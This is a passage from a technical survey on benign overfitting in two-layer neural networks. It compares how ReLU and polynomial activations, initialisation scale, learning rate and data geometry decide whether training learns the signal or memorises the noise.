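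A theorem for q = 2 supports the same conclusion. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies squared ReLU on the basic patch data. If n·SNR² is small, up to logarithms, gradient descent makes the training loss arbitrarily small but leaves a test error of at least 0.24. Like the result of Kou and colleagues, this is an error bound, and it holds under nearly the same conditions on the data. Yet a plain ReLU network can still be almost perfect in this region. Huang and colleagues attribute the different boundaries to the activation.

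Kou and colleagues require the scale of the starting weights, σ_0, to be at most of order √n/(σ_p·d), which is below the smallest value allowed by either of the other two theorems. So no two of these theorems differ only in the activation. The calculation above changes only the activation and gives the same ordering, so the activation is very probably responsible for most of the gap.

The case q = 2 needed its own proof because the dimension that Cao and colleagues require grows without limit as q approaches 2. At q = 2.1, it is already of order m⁴⁰n²².

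### Neurons that specialise and neurons that mix

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, isolated the effect of the activation's power using clusters instead of patches. They trained networks of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters with perpendicular centres, six labelled +1 and four labelled −1. Their activation raises the ReLU to a power p and divides by ‖w‖^(p−1), so doubling a neuron's input weights doubles its output for any p. With p = 1, each neuron that mattered pointed at the average of one class's centres, whereas with p = 3 each pointed at a single centre, and together they covered all ten.

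Early alignment explains this. A small neuron turns towards a weighted sum of the examples, in which each example's weight is now proportional to cos^(p−1) of its angle to the neuron. If a neuron has a cosine of 0.8 with one centre and 0.4 with another, the two have equal weight at p = 1, but at p = 3 the nearer one has four times the weight. Min and Vidal prove a version of this for a training set that contains only the centres. They conjecture that full training ends in the same place, and the experiments support this. All the clusters in their data carry information about the label, but the weighting would favour the nearest noise vector in the same way.

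Huang and colleagues expect squared ReLU with a fixed second layer to behave like plain ReLU with both layers trained, because doubling the trained weights quadruples the output in both cases. If they are right, ordinary ReLU networks, which train both layers, follow the stricter q = 2 boundary.

Min and Vidal's experiment gives a reason for doubt. Doubling all the weights quadruples the output of their networks at every p, yet the neurons mix at p = 1 and specialise at p = 3. In a plain ReLU network, a neuron's output weight scales the gradient from each of its active patches by the same factor. Large neurons therefore grow faster than small ones, but within a neuron, a larger correlation gains no advantage over a smaller one.

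Plain ReLU neurons can still specialise for other reasons. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) starts eight neurons with the same direction and the same contribution to the output, then trains both layers to match a single target feature. Multiplying a neuron's output weight and dividing its input weights by the same factor leaves its contribution unchanged but alters how fast it changes direction. When all eight neurons have the same ratio of output weight to input weights, they share the feature equally. When one has a large output weight relative to its input weights and the other seven have small ones, that neuron learns the feature and the others' contributions go to zero. As it fits the target, it removes the error that would have made the others change direction.

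Both of Wang's networks end up computing the same function, so we can't tell from good predictions whether one neuron or all of them hold a feature.

The mixed neurons in the table depend on the patch data as well as on the plain ReLU, so they needn't appear in every ReLU network. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves that plain ReLU neurons with small starting weights and a zero output layer each align with a single cluster early in training. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), networks learn to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. A ReLU neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it, with small leakage into others, while a quadratic activation often makes training unstable and the neurons highly unequal.

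### Memorised noise beside a learned rule

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studies ReLU networks that learned arithmetic from partly mislabelled data. It splits each neuron's weights into their strongest frequency and the remainder. After training with 80% wrong labels, the strongest frequencies alone gave nearly perfect test accuracy, while the remainder mostly reproduced the wrong labels. The rule and the memorised labels were therefore in the same neurons, as we would expect from the plain ReLU account. The memorisation was harmful here because it badly corrupted the full network's output.

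Replacing the ReLU with a quadratic function after training preserved or improved test accuracy and reduced the fit to the wrong labels. A higher power should have this effect if the rule is each neuron's largest component. The result also shows that the activation affects how strongly stored noise influences the output, separately from its effect on what the network stores.

Memorising noise can even improve classification. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) lets noise patches vary in different directions for different classes. When the noise varies in the same way in every class, the paper recovers the threshold of Kou and colleagues. When it differs between classes, a plain ReLU network can use the noise it has memorised to classify unusual examples whose noise patches strongly show their class's pattern. The benefit is large when noise patches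 overlap much more within a class than between classes. Such patches are no longer pure noise, because they carry information about the label, but a polynomial network that had fitted the data by learning μ first would have stored none of that information.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies kernel regression, where a network's features stay fixed, on a task that requires both learning a rule and memorising unrelated facts. The kernel for one smooth activation, erf, doesn't do both well at once. The trade-off depends on the kernel, so the activation influences memorisation even when features don't compete to be learned first.

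A network with a higher-power activation can learn both the signal and the noise. Huang and colleagues flip a few labels at random at every training step. The squared ReLU network still memorises the noise first, but the flips keep its noise coefficients at a constant size and stop the loss from vanishing. The learned signal therefore keeps growing until the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for a constant C.

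### An experiment that would separate the accounts

To test this directly, one could keep the training set and the random starting weights fixed and change only q, for example to 1, 2 and 3. One could then train each network to the same training loss, measure its test loss and test error, and record every coefficient. With 40 neurons and 200 examples, there are 8,040 coefficients at each step.

At d = 40,000 and a signal length of 20, the networks should differ in test error. A signal length of 100 is a sharper test of what happens to the noise, because every network should then predict well. In the cubic network, a typical noise coefficient should be about 0.002 when the signal correlation reaches 1. In the plain network, it should be 1/25 of the signal coefficient, or 0.2 when the signal coefficient reaches 5. Halving σ_0 should halve the cubic network's noise coefficient and leave the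 plain network's almost unchanged.

The closest published runs, by Huang and colleagues, used 200 examples, a signal of length 2 and σ_p = 0.5, first with q = 2 and then with q = 3. They plotted the ratio of noise to signal coefficients. The q = 2 run had dimension 2,000, which gives an SNR of 0.09, close to that of the worked example. In that run, gradient descent brought the training loss almost to zero, but the noise coefficients far exceeded the signal coefficients and test performance was poor. With q = 3, gradient descent again had lower test accuracy than training with flipped labels. Their q = 4 run also changed the number of examples and the signal length, so it provides little evidence about the effect of q.

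For plain ReLU on the q = 2 data, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) is about 26, so a two-layer network should predict fairly well. Huang and colleagues don't report that run. Their plain ReLU network has three layers and is trained on data with a weaker signal, where the same quantity is only 0.1 and both accounts predict that gradient descent fails.

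## Initialisation scale and learning rate

The theorems so far assume small starting weights and small steps. The scale of the starting weights, σ_0, affects the signal and the noise equally, so making it small does not give the signal an advantage in the race between them.

### Why σ_0 does not pick the winner

Both starting correlations are proportional to σ_0, so σ_0 cancels from the ratio of arrival times, (n/2)·SNR^q. This happens because the activation is a power function. While every g_i is near 1/2, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every update by c^(q−1). The weights then follow the same path, but c times larger and c^(q−2) times faster. With a cubic activation (q = 3), doubling σ_0 halves both arrival times.

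The table uses the earlier cubic network with an SNR of 0.5 (n = 200, d = 40,000, σ_p = 1, m = 20 and η = 1/40,000). The output column gives the standard deviation of the untrained network's output on a training example.

| σ_0 | Signal start | Noise start | Output at the start | Signal arrival (steps) | Noise correlation by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000000007 | 107,000 | 0.0022 |
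| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.000007 | 10,700 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.007 | 1,070 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 6.6 | no race | no race |

In the first three rows, the signal exceeds the noise by the same factor, and the noise grows by the same 9%. In the last row, the untrained network already gives outputs of around ±6.6. An example it classifies correctly by chance therefore has a weight g_i of about 0.001, while a misclassified one has a weight near 1. The calculation comparing signal and noise growth no longer applies, because it assumed that all examples contribute about equally to the gradient.

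A small σ_0 therefore keeps the outputs near zero, and so the weights g_i near 1/2, until some correlation becomes large. It also limits the growth of whichever component, signal or noise, the network does not learn. In the signal theorem of Cao and colleagues, the noise coefficients never exceed σ_0σ_p√d, and in their noise theorem γ never exceeds order σ_0‖μ‖. The component that the network learns reaches constant size whatever σ_0 is, so smaller starting weights leave less noise in a network that learns the signal and less signal in one that memorises the noise.

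σ_0 cancels exactly only for a pure power above 2. At q = 2, the result still depends on σ_0 through a ratio of logarithms. With an SNR of 0.1, the noise correlations take 63% as long as the signal at σ_0 = 0.0001 and 85% as long at σ_0 = 0.00000001, so a smaller initialisation helps the signal slightly. With Allen-Zhu and Li's smoothed ReLU, σ_0 can also affect the result, because the race between signal and noise depends on the correlations starting below the threshold ϱ.

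### The allowed range for polynomial ReLU

The limits that Cao and colleagues place on σ_0 are easier to read in terms of β = σ_0σ_p√d, the typical size of a noise correlation at the start. When the signal is shorter than the noise and q = 3, the condition is, up to logarithms,

n/√d ≤ β ≤ 1/(m²n)

For general q the upper limit is m^(−2/(q−2)) · n^(−max(1, 1/(q−2))).

The upper limit on β comes from a later part of the proof and is much stricter than the small constant needed to keep the first outputs small. After the network has learned the signal, training on the remaining loss can still add about m²·SNR^(−2)·β^(q−1) to a noise coefficient. The signal theorem assumes that n·SNR^q is large, so SNR^(−2) is at most about n^(2/q). The addition therefore stays below β if m²·n^(2/q)·β^(q−2) is below 1, which for q = 3 means β below 1/(m²n^(2/3)).

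A neuron's response to a fresh noise patch is Gaussian with a standard deviation of about β, so it exceeds 1/2 with a probability of roughly exp(−1/(8β²)). If β is below 1/n by a logarithmic factor, this probability is below exp(−n²), which is the second term in the bound on the test loss, 6ε + exp(−n²). This term shrinks as n grows because the theorem requires smaller starting weights for larger n. With σ_0 and d held fixed, the probability would not depend on n. Cao and colleagues call it remarkable that the loss falls exponentially with the number of examples, but the fall in this term does not come from additional examples teaching the network more.

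The lower limit comes from the noise theorem, whose proof has to show that the network memorises every training example. For each example i, some neuron starts with a correlation of at least β/4 with the example's noise vector ξ_i. As that neuron stores other noise vectors, their small overlaps with ξ_i raise or lower the correlation. If the correlation fell below zero, the activation would have zero slope and the neuron would stop learning the example. In the worst case, n overlaps of order 1/√d all have the same sign and add up to n/√d. The lower limit keeps this total below 0.4 times the starting correlation.

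Overlaps with random signs add up to much less, but even these can matter. In the worked example, storing five noise vectors with coefficients of 1 shifts a neuron's correlation with a sixth by about 0.011, and that correlation starts at only about 0.02. If σ_0 were ten times smaller, the first few memorised patches would largely determine which neurons respond to the others. The network might still memorise everything, but the proof would no longer establish which neuron learns which example.

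The theorems need such high dimensions because the lower limit must be below the upper one. For q = 3, this requires √d to be at least m²n², or d at least m⁴n⁴, which is the condition on the dimension that Cao and colleagues state. With n = 200, m = 20 and d = 40,000, β would have to be above 1 and below 1/80,000, so no σ_0 qualifies. For the same n and m, d would have to be at least about 2.6 × 10¹⁴. The proof of the signal theorem doesn't appear to use the lower limit, so that theorem may hold in far smaller dimensions.

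### The limit for plain ReLU

Kou and colleagues set no lower limit on the initialisation scale. With plain ReLU, an example's own contribution to the gradient outweighs the effect of its overlaps with other examples from the first step, so a tiny positive initial correlation works as well as a larger one.

Kou and colleagues set an upper limit on the initialisation scale σ_0, which for signals in their range amounts to β ≤ √(n/d)/C for a large constant C. This limit is at least √n times smaller than the smallest β in the noise theorem of Cao and colleagues. Kou and colleagues say it ensures that gradient descent can minimise the training loss. It may also serve another purpose, because √(n/d) is the size of a neuron's response to a new noise patch when the neuron has stored noise vectors with coefficients of constant size. Below the limit, the starting weights add less to this response than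 the memorised noise does, which would explain why σ_0 does not appear in the threshold n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d).

The simulation also broke this condition because it used PyTorch's default initialisation, which draws each weight uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d for a layer with d inputs. With σ_p = 1, this gives a β of about 0.58 in any dimension, while √(n/d) falls from 0.45 at d = 100 to 0.13 at d = 1,100. Benign overfitting still appeared, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

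### Large starting weights and the kernel regime

Training changes a neuron's weights only along μ and the training noise vectors, so most of the initial weight vector remains. A fresh noise patch lies almost entirely in the other directions, so the unchanged part of the weights still responds to it at random.

In the plain ReLU network with a signal of length 8, the signal contributes about 2.2 to the output on a new input when the training loss is 0.0001. With 20 neurons in each group, the starting weights contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.19β. This is 0.004 at σ_0 = 0.0001, which is negligible. At σ_0 = 0.1 it is 3.7, and if the signal still contributes 2.2, the network misclassifies about 28% of new inputs. Training for roughly 10,000 times as many steps would reduce the training loss to about 0.00000001 and double the signal's contribution, but the error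 would still be about 12%. Weight decay would remove the random part much sooner, since fitting the training data never restores it.

Large starting weights also change how the network learns. A wide network whose correlations start large can fit the training set while changing each correlation by only a small fraction. The slopes φ′ then hardly change, and training is in the neural tangent kernel regime (also called lazy training). The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another.

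For the patch model, we can work out this kernel's effect directly. Suppose every slope stays at its starting value. A step on one car changes the output on another car through their shared signal patch, in proportion to ‖μ‖² times the squared slope at the signal correlation. A step on a car also changes that car's own output through its noise patch, in proportion to σ_p²d times the squared slope at the noise correlation. The slopes are proportional to the starting correlations raised to the power q − 1. With n/2 cars pushing the signal, the signal's part of the output on a training example, divided by the noise's part, is

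(n/2) · SNR² · SNR^(2(q−1)) = (n/2)·SNR^(2q)

With a cubic activation and n = 200, this is 1.6 at an SNR of 0.5 and 0.07 at an SNR of 0.3. In the race, by contrast, the signal correlation at an SNR of 0.3 arrives 2.7 times sooner than the noise correlation and then supplies most of the output. The kernel regime removes this advantage because the slope at the signal can't grow.

With plain ReLU and large starting weights, the ratio is (n/2)·SNR², half its value with small starting weights, because neurons that don't respond to the signal at the start never turn towards it. The second explanation otherwise still holds, since it doesn't depend on changing slopes. Large starting weights harm plain ReLU mainly through the random response that remains. With polynomial ReLU, they also stop the race between signal and noise.

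Cao and colleagues distinguish their analysis from the kernel regime by how far the weights move. In the kernel regime the total distance stays of constant order, while in theirs it can grow as a power of m. Distance alone can mislead in high dimension, so a better test is whether the activation slopes change. At σ_0 = 0.0001, a neuron's weight vector starts with length 0.02. Moving it by only 0.01, half that length, can raise its signal correlation from 0.01 to 1, which increases the slope of the cubic activation at the signal 10,000-fold.

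A network whose training stays close to a kernel method can still overfit benignly. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove this for plain ReLU without a patch model, on inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The dimension stays fixed as the number of examples grows, so the result doesn't depend on noise vectors being nearly perpendicular. The initialisation combines ordinary Gaussian weights with neurons that at first respond only to inputs in a small cap of the sphere, and the caps shrink as the data set grows. Training approximates a kernel method, and its limit is a smooth function plus narrow spikes that fit the smooth function's errors at the training points. Both the training error and the test error above the unavoidable minimum go to zero.

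Like the stored noise vectors in the patch network, the spikes fit the training labels without affecting most new inputs. High dimension makes this possible in the patch network, whereas Park and colleagues achieve it by designing the starting weights. Their result is about a special initialisation, so it gives little guidance on what would happen with an ordinary Gaussian initialisation in fixed dimension.

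### When the second layer also trains

Cao and Kou keep the second layer of their networks fixed at ±1/m. Shang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters*, train both layers of a plain ReLU patch network and find that the initial scale of the second layer determines how training proceeds. If the second-layer weights start large, they hardly change while the first layer grows quickly, much as if they were fixed. If they start small, the first layer grows until it reaches a certain ratio to the second, and then both grow together at that ratio.

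Let a be a ReLU neuron's output weight and w its input weights. The neuron's output doubles if either a or w doubles, so gradient descent with very small steps changes a² and ‖w‖² by the same amount, and a² − ‖w‖² stays constant.

In the example with μ of length 8 and 20 neurons per group, a network with output weights fixed at 0.05 reaches a margin of 1 once each neuron has grown by a length of about 0.06. The margin depends on the product of the output weight a and the growth in w, which here is about 0.003. If a starts at 1, w only has to grow by 0.003, and a rises by about 0.000005. If a starts at 0.001, both layers have to grow, and a and w both end up near 0.055. If a starts at 1/m, as in the fixed-layer theorems, it rises from 0.05 to about 0.07, so training the second layer would make some difference.

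This also shows that there is no absolute standard for a small σ_0. With a = 1, correlations of 0.05 are enough for a margin of 1, so starting correlations of 0.02 are no longer negligible. This is consistent with Shang and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting, which involve the initialisation scale as well as the SNR. They prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the test error for both large and small output weights.

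### Small learning rates only change the timing

The learning rate η multiplies the signal and noise updates by the same factor. When steps are small, halving η doubles the number of steps but barely changes the path. The training times in both papers are proportional to 1/η, and neither n·SNR^q nor n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) contains η.

Cao and colleagues require η to be at most about the smaller of 1/‖μ‖² and 1/(σ_p²d). The rate of 1/40,000 in the worked example is at this limit, apart from constants and logarithms. The limit stops a single step from making a coefficient far too large. It is also used in the argument that training approaches a set of target weights. Each step reduces the squared distance to the target by an amount proportional to ηL, where L is the training loss, but overshooting adds back η² times the squared length of the gradient. That squared length is at most of order L times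 the larger of ‖μ‖² and σ_p²d, so below the limit overshooting adds back at most ηL. This reduces the guaranteed progress from 2q·ηL to (2q − 1)·ηL.

For plain ReLU, Kou and colleagues require η to be below a small constant times n/(σ_p²d), and below a second limit that is weaker in this example. This allows steps about n times larger, or 1/200 before the constant. Their proof requires the network to fit all examples at a similar pace, and the limit prevents a single step from fitting one example much more than the others. Their simulation used a rate of 0.1, while n/(σ_p²d) was 0.2 at the smallest dimension and 0.018 at the largest, so much of the simulation also ran above the limit.

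### Large learning rates

Once the steps are too large for training to follow a smooth path, the learning rate can affect what the network learns. In an early example from 2019, Li, Wei and Ma showed that a large initial rate made the network learn the noisy but general component before the memorisable one. Their analysis used random noise to model the effect of training on a few examples at a time. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues described another effect of large steps, which they called the edge of stability. They found that training often raises the curvature of the loss until it hovers just above 2/η, the level at which gradient descent starts to overshoot.

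*Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies overshooting in the patch model. Each input has three patches. One holds a weak signal yv in every input. Another holds a strong signal yu, with u much longer than v, except in a small fraction of inputs, where it holds noise instead. The third is always noise. A network that learns only u fails on inputs without it. The activation is squared ReLU, the loss is (f(x) − y)²/2, and each training step uses one example.

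To see what oscillation does, consider a single training example that contains both signals and no noise, and write F for y·f(x), which should equal 1. Let x be a neuron's correlation with the strong signal and z its correlation with the weak one. Because squared ReLU has slope 2x, each step multiplies the correlations:

x ← x·(1 + k(1 − F)), with k = 2η‖u‖²/m

z ← z·(1 + k(‖v‖²/‖u‖²)(1 − F))

With a small learning rate, F rises smoothly to 1 and both correlations stop growing. If the strong signal is five times as long as the weak one, z grows a twenty-fifth as fast as x in relative terms. By the time x has grown 100-fold, z has grown by a factor of 100^(1/25), or about 1.2.

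With a large learning rate, F overshoots 1 and the next step pushes it back too far, so it oscillates. Near F = 1, each step multiplies the error by about 1 − 2k, so the oscillation lasts only if k is above 1. At k = 1.2, with z still tiny, F settles into alternating between 1.30 and 0.53. The strong correlation shrinks by 36% after the first value and grows by 56% after the second, which returns it to where it was. Undoing a fall takes a larger percentage rise, so F must fall short of 1 by more than it overshoots, and its average is 0.92.

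The same errors affect the weak correlation on a smaller scale. It shrinks by 1.4% and then grows by 2.2%, a net gain of 0.8% every two steps. After about 1,200 steps it is 100 times larger, while the strong correlation has had no net growth. Lu and colleagues prove this more generally by showing that the sum of the shortfalls grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The paper's theorem for many examples assumes the oscillation without proving it. Specifically, it assumes that F differs from 1 by at least some δ between 0.2 and 0.8 on every step that uses an example with the strong signal. Under this assumption, the weak signal contributes at least δ/4 to the output at some step for at least one of the two classes. With a learning rate of at most m/(6‖u‖²), the weak signal's correlation stays at its initial size.

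The theorem also requires a learning rate between m/(4‖u‖²) and 2m/(5‖u‖²), which means k is between 0.5 and 0.8. Lu and colleagues chose this range to keep the correlations bounded and their signs fixed. But in the calculation above, an oscillation with k below 1 dies out, so the required learning rate seems incompatible with the assumed oscillation, at least for a single example.

Lu and colleagues simulated learning rates of 1.2 and 0.1, both outside the range the theorem covers. With eight neurons per group and a strong signal of length 2, k equals η, so that range is 0.5 to 0.8. The weak signal had length 0.4, a fifth of the strong one, although the theorem allows at most a hundredth. Two of the 16 training examples lacked the strong signal. At a rate of 1.2, the outputs on examples with the strong signal oscillated and the weak signal grew, while at 0.1 the weak signal stayed near its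 starting size.

Over five runs with 32 test inputs each, test accuracy averaged 99.38% at the large learning rate and 93.75% at the small one, which is one mistake and ten mistakes out of 160. Twenty of the 160 inputs lacked the strong signal. If all ten mistakes at the small rate were among those twenty, the network classified half of them correctly, as expected from guessing. The sample is small, but the results fit the mechanism, and the calculation for k = 1.2 supports it without relying on the theorem.

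Lu and colleagues argue that oscillation would also help in the basic patch model when the SNR is low, with the noise patch in the role of the strong signal. The signal would even have an advantage there, because the shortfalls of every example in its class contribute to its growth. With 200 examples and an SNR of 0.1, if each noise patch oscillated as in the cycle above, the signal correlation would grow by about 10% per pass through the data, doubling every seven passes. A network that memorises at a small learning rate might then learn the signal at a large one.

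That argument depends on the squared loss, which pushes an output back down when it exceeds its target. Under the logistic loss that Cao and Kou use, g_i is always positive, so an example never lowers its own margin, however large that margin is, and can't produce the cycle alone. Any lasting oscillation would have to come from examples that push the same neuron in different directions, and the calculation above doesn't show that such an oscillation would favour the signal.

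## How the geometry of the data decides the outcome

The basic patch model makes the signal easier to learn in several ways. Every input in a class carries the same signal vector, the noise is perpendicular to it and independent of the label, there is only one noise patch, and no noise vector repeats. Real data satisfy none of these conditions exactly, and some matter far more than others.

### Noise that overlaps with the signal

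If the noise varies in every direction, each noise patch has a small component along μ, with a typical size of σ_p and a random sign. A noise patch that activates a neuron then also nudges the neuron's signal correlation up or down. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, estimate when these nudges matter for an activation that behaves like z^q near zero. In the notation used here, the combined push of the noise patches on the signal correlation, relative to the push of the signal patches, starts at about

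√(2/(nd)) / SNR^q

For the cubic network with n = 200 and d = 40,000, this is 0.4% at an SNR of 0.5 and 5% at the break-even SNR of 0.22. Both figures depend on the random signs mostly cancelling. Training makes the weights depend on the noise, which makes cancellation hard to prove, so Shen and colleagues assume the worst case, where all the nudges point the same way and the figures rise to 4% and 50%.

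At the break-even point, the first ratio equals √(n/(2d)), so the overlap is harmless when d is much larger than n. The same is true for plain ReLU, because the theorem of Kou and colleagues already accounts for the overlap.

### Many noise patches

Giving each input P independent noise patches changes little when the activation is cubic. Each noise correlation grows at the same rate as before, because its growth depends almost entirely on its own patch, and the signal's rate is also unchanged. The only difference is that, with more patches, one of them is more likely to start with an unusually large correlation. Shen and colleagues note that their results also hold when several patches carry independent noise.

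With plain ReLU, the contributions of the noise patches add up. A neuron stores P times as many noise vectors, which makes its response to one fresh noise patch √P times larger. A new input also has P fresh noise patches, whose random responses add up to another factor of √P. The signal's contribution relative to the noise therefore falls by a factor of P, and the break-even length of μ rises by a factor of √P.

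By this rough count, increasing the number of noise patches from 1 to 128 raises the break-even length from 3.8 to about 43 for plain ReLU, but only from 43 to about 53 for the cubic activation. Plain ReLU therefore loses almost all of its large advantage over the cubic activation.

The activation matters even more if the background patches contain faint traces of the signal. In the data of Shen and colleagues, these patches can contain small multiples of −yμ, which point to the wrong class. Suppose half of all inputs have 1,000 background patches that each contain −0.01yμ, and the other half have none. A linear rule along μ gets +y from the signal patch and −10y from the traces, so it misclassifies the first half. Reversing its sign makes it misclassify the second half instead.

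Plain ReLU without a bias can't solve this problem either. Its output is proportional to its input when the input is positive, so a thousand responses of 0.01 still add up to 10, and no choice of weights classifies all four kinds of input correctly. A cubic activation reduces each trace to a millionth of the signal's response, and their sum to a thousandth.

### Noise vectors that recur

A noise vector in the basic model belongs to a single example, so the network's correlation with it grows slowly. Suppose the same hedge appears in 25 of the car photographs and in none of the cat photographs. At an SNR of 0.5 and q = 3, the network's correlation with the hedge grows at the same rate as its correlation with the signal. Since the hedge correlation also starts twice as large, it becomes large in half the time, and the network learns the hedge first.

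If the hedge also appears in 15 cat photographs, those push the other way, leaving the net push of 10 examples. The hedge then takes 1.25 times as long as the signal. Shen and colleagues give the general rule that growth depends on the difference between the vector's frequencies in the two classes. They present this as a heuristic, without proof.

The signal has an advantage because it repeats across examples with the same label, and any other feature that does so has the same advantage. For example, if hedges often appear beside cars in the training images, gradient descent can learn to use hedges to identify cars. Training proceeds the same way whether hedges accompany cars everywhere or only in the training set. Learning the hedge is a mistake only if the correlation fails in new data.

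### Two signals for the same class

In the multi-view model of Allen-Zhu and Li, each of k classes has two signals of its own, and all 2k signals are perpendicular unit vectors. An input consists of k² patches, built as follows:

- In a multi-view input, both signals of the input's class appear, each with a total weight of at least 1, spread over a few patches.
- In a single-view input, only one of them appears at full weight and the other is faint. A fraction s of all inputs are of this kind.
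- A few signals of other classes also appear, with a total weight of at most 0.4 each in multi-view inputs and much less in single-view ones.
- All patches contain Gaussian noise and faint traces of other signals.

The two signals of a class now compete with each other as well as with the noise. Suppose q = 4, as in the main version of the theorem, and the largest starting correlation is 1.9 standard deviations for headlights and 1.6 for wheels. If the two signals are equally strong and common, headlights become large first, when the wheel correlation is still less than twice its starting value. Wheels would need 1.41 times as long to become large.

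A consistently stronger signal is more likely to be learned, but the network can still learn a weaker one instead. If headlights have 10% more weight than wheels, their correlation grows 1.1⁴ = 1.46 times as fast. A starting correlation 21% larger for wheels offsets this. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for nearly every class, the random starting weights determine which of the two signals the network learns, and it never learns the other.

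The network then memorises the examples it can't classify using the first signal, and its test error is about half of s. The theorem covers training sets with about k^0.2 single-view examples per class and holds with high probability for large k. By the race formula, whether the network learns the second signal depends on the number of leftover examples rather than their share of the training set, so with a much larger training set it should eventually learn the second signal too.

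The theorem's assumption of large k is a strong one. In the paper's illustrative setting, the faint signal in a single-view input has weight k^(−0.01). This must be smaller than the weight of other classes' signals, which is one over a power of log k. Even if that power is one, there must be more than 10^280 classes. The formal version allows a wider range of parameters, but it is still an asymptotic result.

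A single network has enough capacity to learn both signals. Networks that start from different random weights learn different signals, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the average of several networks' outputs has a test error of at most 0.001s. They prove the same bound for a single new network trained on both this average and the labels. The average may, for example, score a car as slightly cat-like because its headlight resembles a cat's eye. To reproduce such outputs, the new network must respond to both signals of the cat class, even when it already classifies everything correctly.

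### Rare signals, and how augmentation helps

Shen and colleagues consider inputs that each carry exactly one of K signals, some much rarer than others. For example, cows may face right in most photographs and left in a few. Because the signals are perpendicular, the network learns nothing about right-facing cows from left-facing ones. It therefore learns signal k before the noise only if (n_k/2)·SNR^q is above 1, where n_k is the number of examples that carry signal k, rather than the total number of examples n.

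For plain ReLU, the outcome depends instead on n_k²‖μ‖⁴/(nσ_p⁴d), because the signal part of a neuron is proportional to n_k, while the random response to new noise still comes from all n examples. The table shows how many examples of a signal each network needs, again with n = 200, d = 40,000 and σ_p = 1.

| Length of the signal | Examples needed, cubic | Examples needed, plain ReLU |
|---|---|---|
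| 100 | 16 | 1 |
| 60 | 74 | 1 |
| 40 | 250 | 2 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 7 |

The last two numbers for the cubic network exceed the size of the training set, so it would not learn such signals even if every example contained them. The plain ReLU figures agree with the cutoff that Shen and colleagues derive for a linear rule that multiplies each patch by its label and averages the results. They conclude that nonlinear networks learn noise instead of signal at higher signal-to-noise ratios than linear ones. Judging by the table, this seems true of networks whose activation is flat near zero, but much less so of plain ReLU.

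Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirror images. In the model of Shen and colleagues, each alteration turns every signal into another signal, and the augmented set contains all K versions of each example. Every signal then appears in n examples. Each noise vector still appears in only one, because its altered copies are nearly perpendicular to it and to each other.

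In a dataset of 200 examples with five signals of length 100, if the most common signal appears in 150 examples, each of the others appears in about 12. The cubic network would fit the examples with these rarer signals by learning their noise patches instead. After augmentation, each signal appears in 200 examples, and the network would take 12.5 times as long to learn the noise as to learn any of the signals.

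The theorem compares networks trained with and without augmentation, each at the first moment it fits its whole training set with a constant margin. Without augmentation, the test error is at least slightly under half the rare signals' combined share of the data. In one set of parameters that satisfies the conditions, rare signals make up half of the data, so this network misclassifies almost a quarter of new inputs. With augmentation, the error is close to zero. The theorem doesn't rule out the network trained without augmentation learning the rare signals later, although little loss remains to drive this.

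Adding training data can even reduce accuracy if the new examples all have the signal in the same position. Shen and colleagues trained a small convolutional ReLU network on inputs of 15 pixels, with the signal in one pixel and noise in the others. They began with a training set in which the signal was equally common at every position, then added examples with the signal at the third pixel. Unless the noise was very strong, accuracy on a balanced test set stayed the same or fell.

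They also tested recurring noise on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, using ResNet20, a small image network. They added one fixed row of random pixels to some of the photographs, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. Moving the row up or down by up to two pixels in each pass through the data improved accuracy on clean test images, even when the row's position still identified the class. The rest of each photograph stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from making the row harder to learn.

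### Easy and hard signals with imperfect labels

Rare signals are hard to learn because they have few examples, but a signal can also be hard to learn because its labels are unreliable. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study this second problem in weak-to-strong training, where a more capable model learns from labels that a less capable one produced.

Each input has one noise patch and two signal patches. An easy signal always has the same sign within a class, while a hard signal ν appears as +ν or −ν, both of which indicate the same class. Some inputs have only easy signals, some have only hard ones, and some have one of each. The weak model is a linear rule that applies the same weights to every patch. It can't use the hard signal, because any weights that raise the output for +ν lower it equally for −ν. It therefore labels the easy and mixed inputs almost perfectly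 but does no better than chance on the hard-only ones.

The strong model, a plain ReLU network, learns from these labels. The correct and incorrect labels on the hard-only examples cancel, which leaves the mixed examples to teach the hard signal. Their easy signal has earned them a correct label, and the hard signal comes along with it. If p_b is the share of mixed inputs, the deciding quantity is

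n·p_b²·‖ν‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d)

This is the rare-signal quantity for plain ReLU with n_k = p_b·n. Oh and colleagues prove that, while noise memorisation still dominates training, the network learns the hard signal if this quantity exceeds one constant. If the quantity is below another constant, the network's test error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. The theorem also requires mixed inputs to be far more common than hard-only ones.

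With much more data, signals dominate training, and the result depends on when training stops. Early on, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including those that the weak model labelled wrongly, and it is almost always right on new inputs. Oh and colleagues have no theorem for later training, but in their experiments it undid much of this early success.

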